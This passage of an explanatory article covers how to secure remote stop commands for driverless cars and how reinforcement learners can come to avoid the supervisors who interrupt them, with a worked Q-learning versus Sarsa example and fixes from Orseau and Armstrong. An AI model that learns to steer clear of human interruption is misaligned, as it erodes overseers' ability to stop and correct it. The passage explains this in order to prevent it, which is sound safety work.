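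The eleven autumn incidents may have happened because Waymo's cars met more closures after the company expanded its service areas in August, not because the software had become worse. To tell whether the June update had helped, the DMV would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly as well as how many they entered.

### Keeping a stop command out of the wrong hands

An attacker could use a command that stops every car in a city to block streets or extort money from the company. An employee could also block streets by mistake, as may have happened in Wuhan.

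Authentication lets the car or the company check that a command came from someone entitled to send it. A computer can check a digital signature in milliseconds, so the delay comes from people who have lost their credentials or never received them, as may happen to a firefighter from a neighbouring city during a large emergency. Hand signals can't be checked this way, and Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A car could reasonably stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but require confirmation before breaking a traffic rule on a stranger's instruction.

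Requiring two people to approve an order helps protect against an authorised person who is mistaken or malicious, which authentication does not. If each approver lets through 1 harmful order in 100, and they judge independently, both let through 1 in 10,000. The second approval might take 30 seconds, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres. That delay is too long for a car about to enter a work zone, but tolerable for an order to park a whole fleet.

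Geographical limits reduce the number of cars one command can affect. Suppose 1,000 cars are spread evenly over 3,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan. A credential that works only within 1 km of its holder reaches about one car on average, though it might reach ten or twenty in a busy district. The limit adds almost no delay to the response to a small emergency, but in a large one, several officials must send commands or a senior official must approve a wider area.

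Local control, such as a switch or steering wheel that a firefighter can use, has the narrowest reach because someone has to be at the car to use or misuse it. It works without a network, but it is the slowest way to clear many cars.

Logging records who sent each command, what the car had detected and how it responded. It takes almost no time and prevents nothing directly, but it deters misuse by insiders and lets investigators find errors. Without a record of the question and answer in Austin, investigators could easily have blamed the software alone. The company should store the log where the people whose commands are recorded cannot alter it.

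These protections work best if they are stricter for commands that reach more cars. One authenticated person should be able to stop one car immediately. An order to stop hundreds should need a second approval and should tell the cars to park, because stopping a fleet in its lanes would achieve much of what an attacker wants. Restarting the fleet can be slower still, since the cars are already parked safely.

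### Learning systems that people interrupt

Commands from outside could also cause a problem if the car's software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that lead to higher totals. If interruptions reduce its rewards, the software may learn to avoid the places or situations where people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines which learning rules have this bias.

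Suppose a program chooses between two roads. Road B always earns 7 points. Road A earns 10 if the car drives on, but on half the trips a supervisor makes it stop, and it earns only 2. Two common learning rules value road A differently:

- Q-learning values a choice by the best action available next. It gives road A a value of 10 and keeps preferring it, however often the supervisor intervenes.
- Sarsa values a choice by the action that actually follows, including a forced stop. It gives road A an average value of 6, so the program switches to road B and avoids the supervisor.

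Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible as well. The modified Sarsa replaces the forced action in its calculation with the action the program would have chosen itself. The proofs assume the program gets enough uninterrupted experience to explore its options, and they describe what it learns in the long run. They do not automatically apply to the large neural networks that modern systems use.

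A program that is unbiased by interruptions also learns nothing from them. If the supervisor stopped the car because road A passes a school, the program will keep favoring road A until engineers include that danger in its rewards.

Engineers can introduce the same bias even if the car itself doesn't learn. If they compare two versions of the software by average trip time and count every police stop as a delay, they will tend to choose the version that is better at avoiding police. They can prevent this by leaving those stops out of the trip times and checking separately whether each version obeyed the officers.
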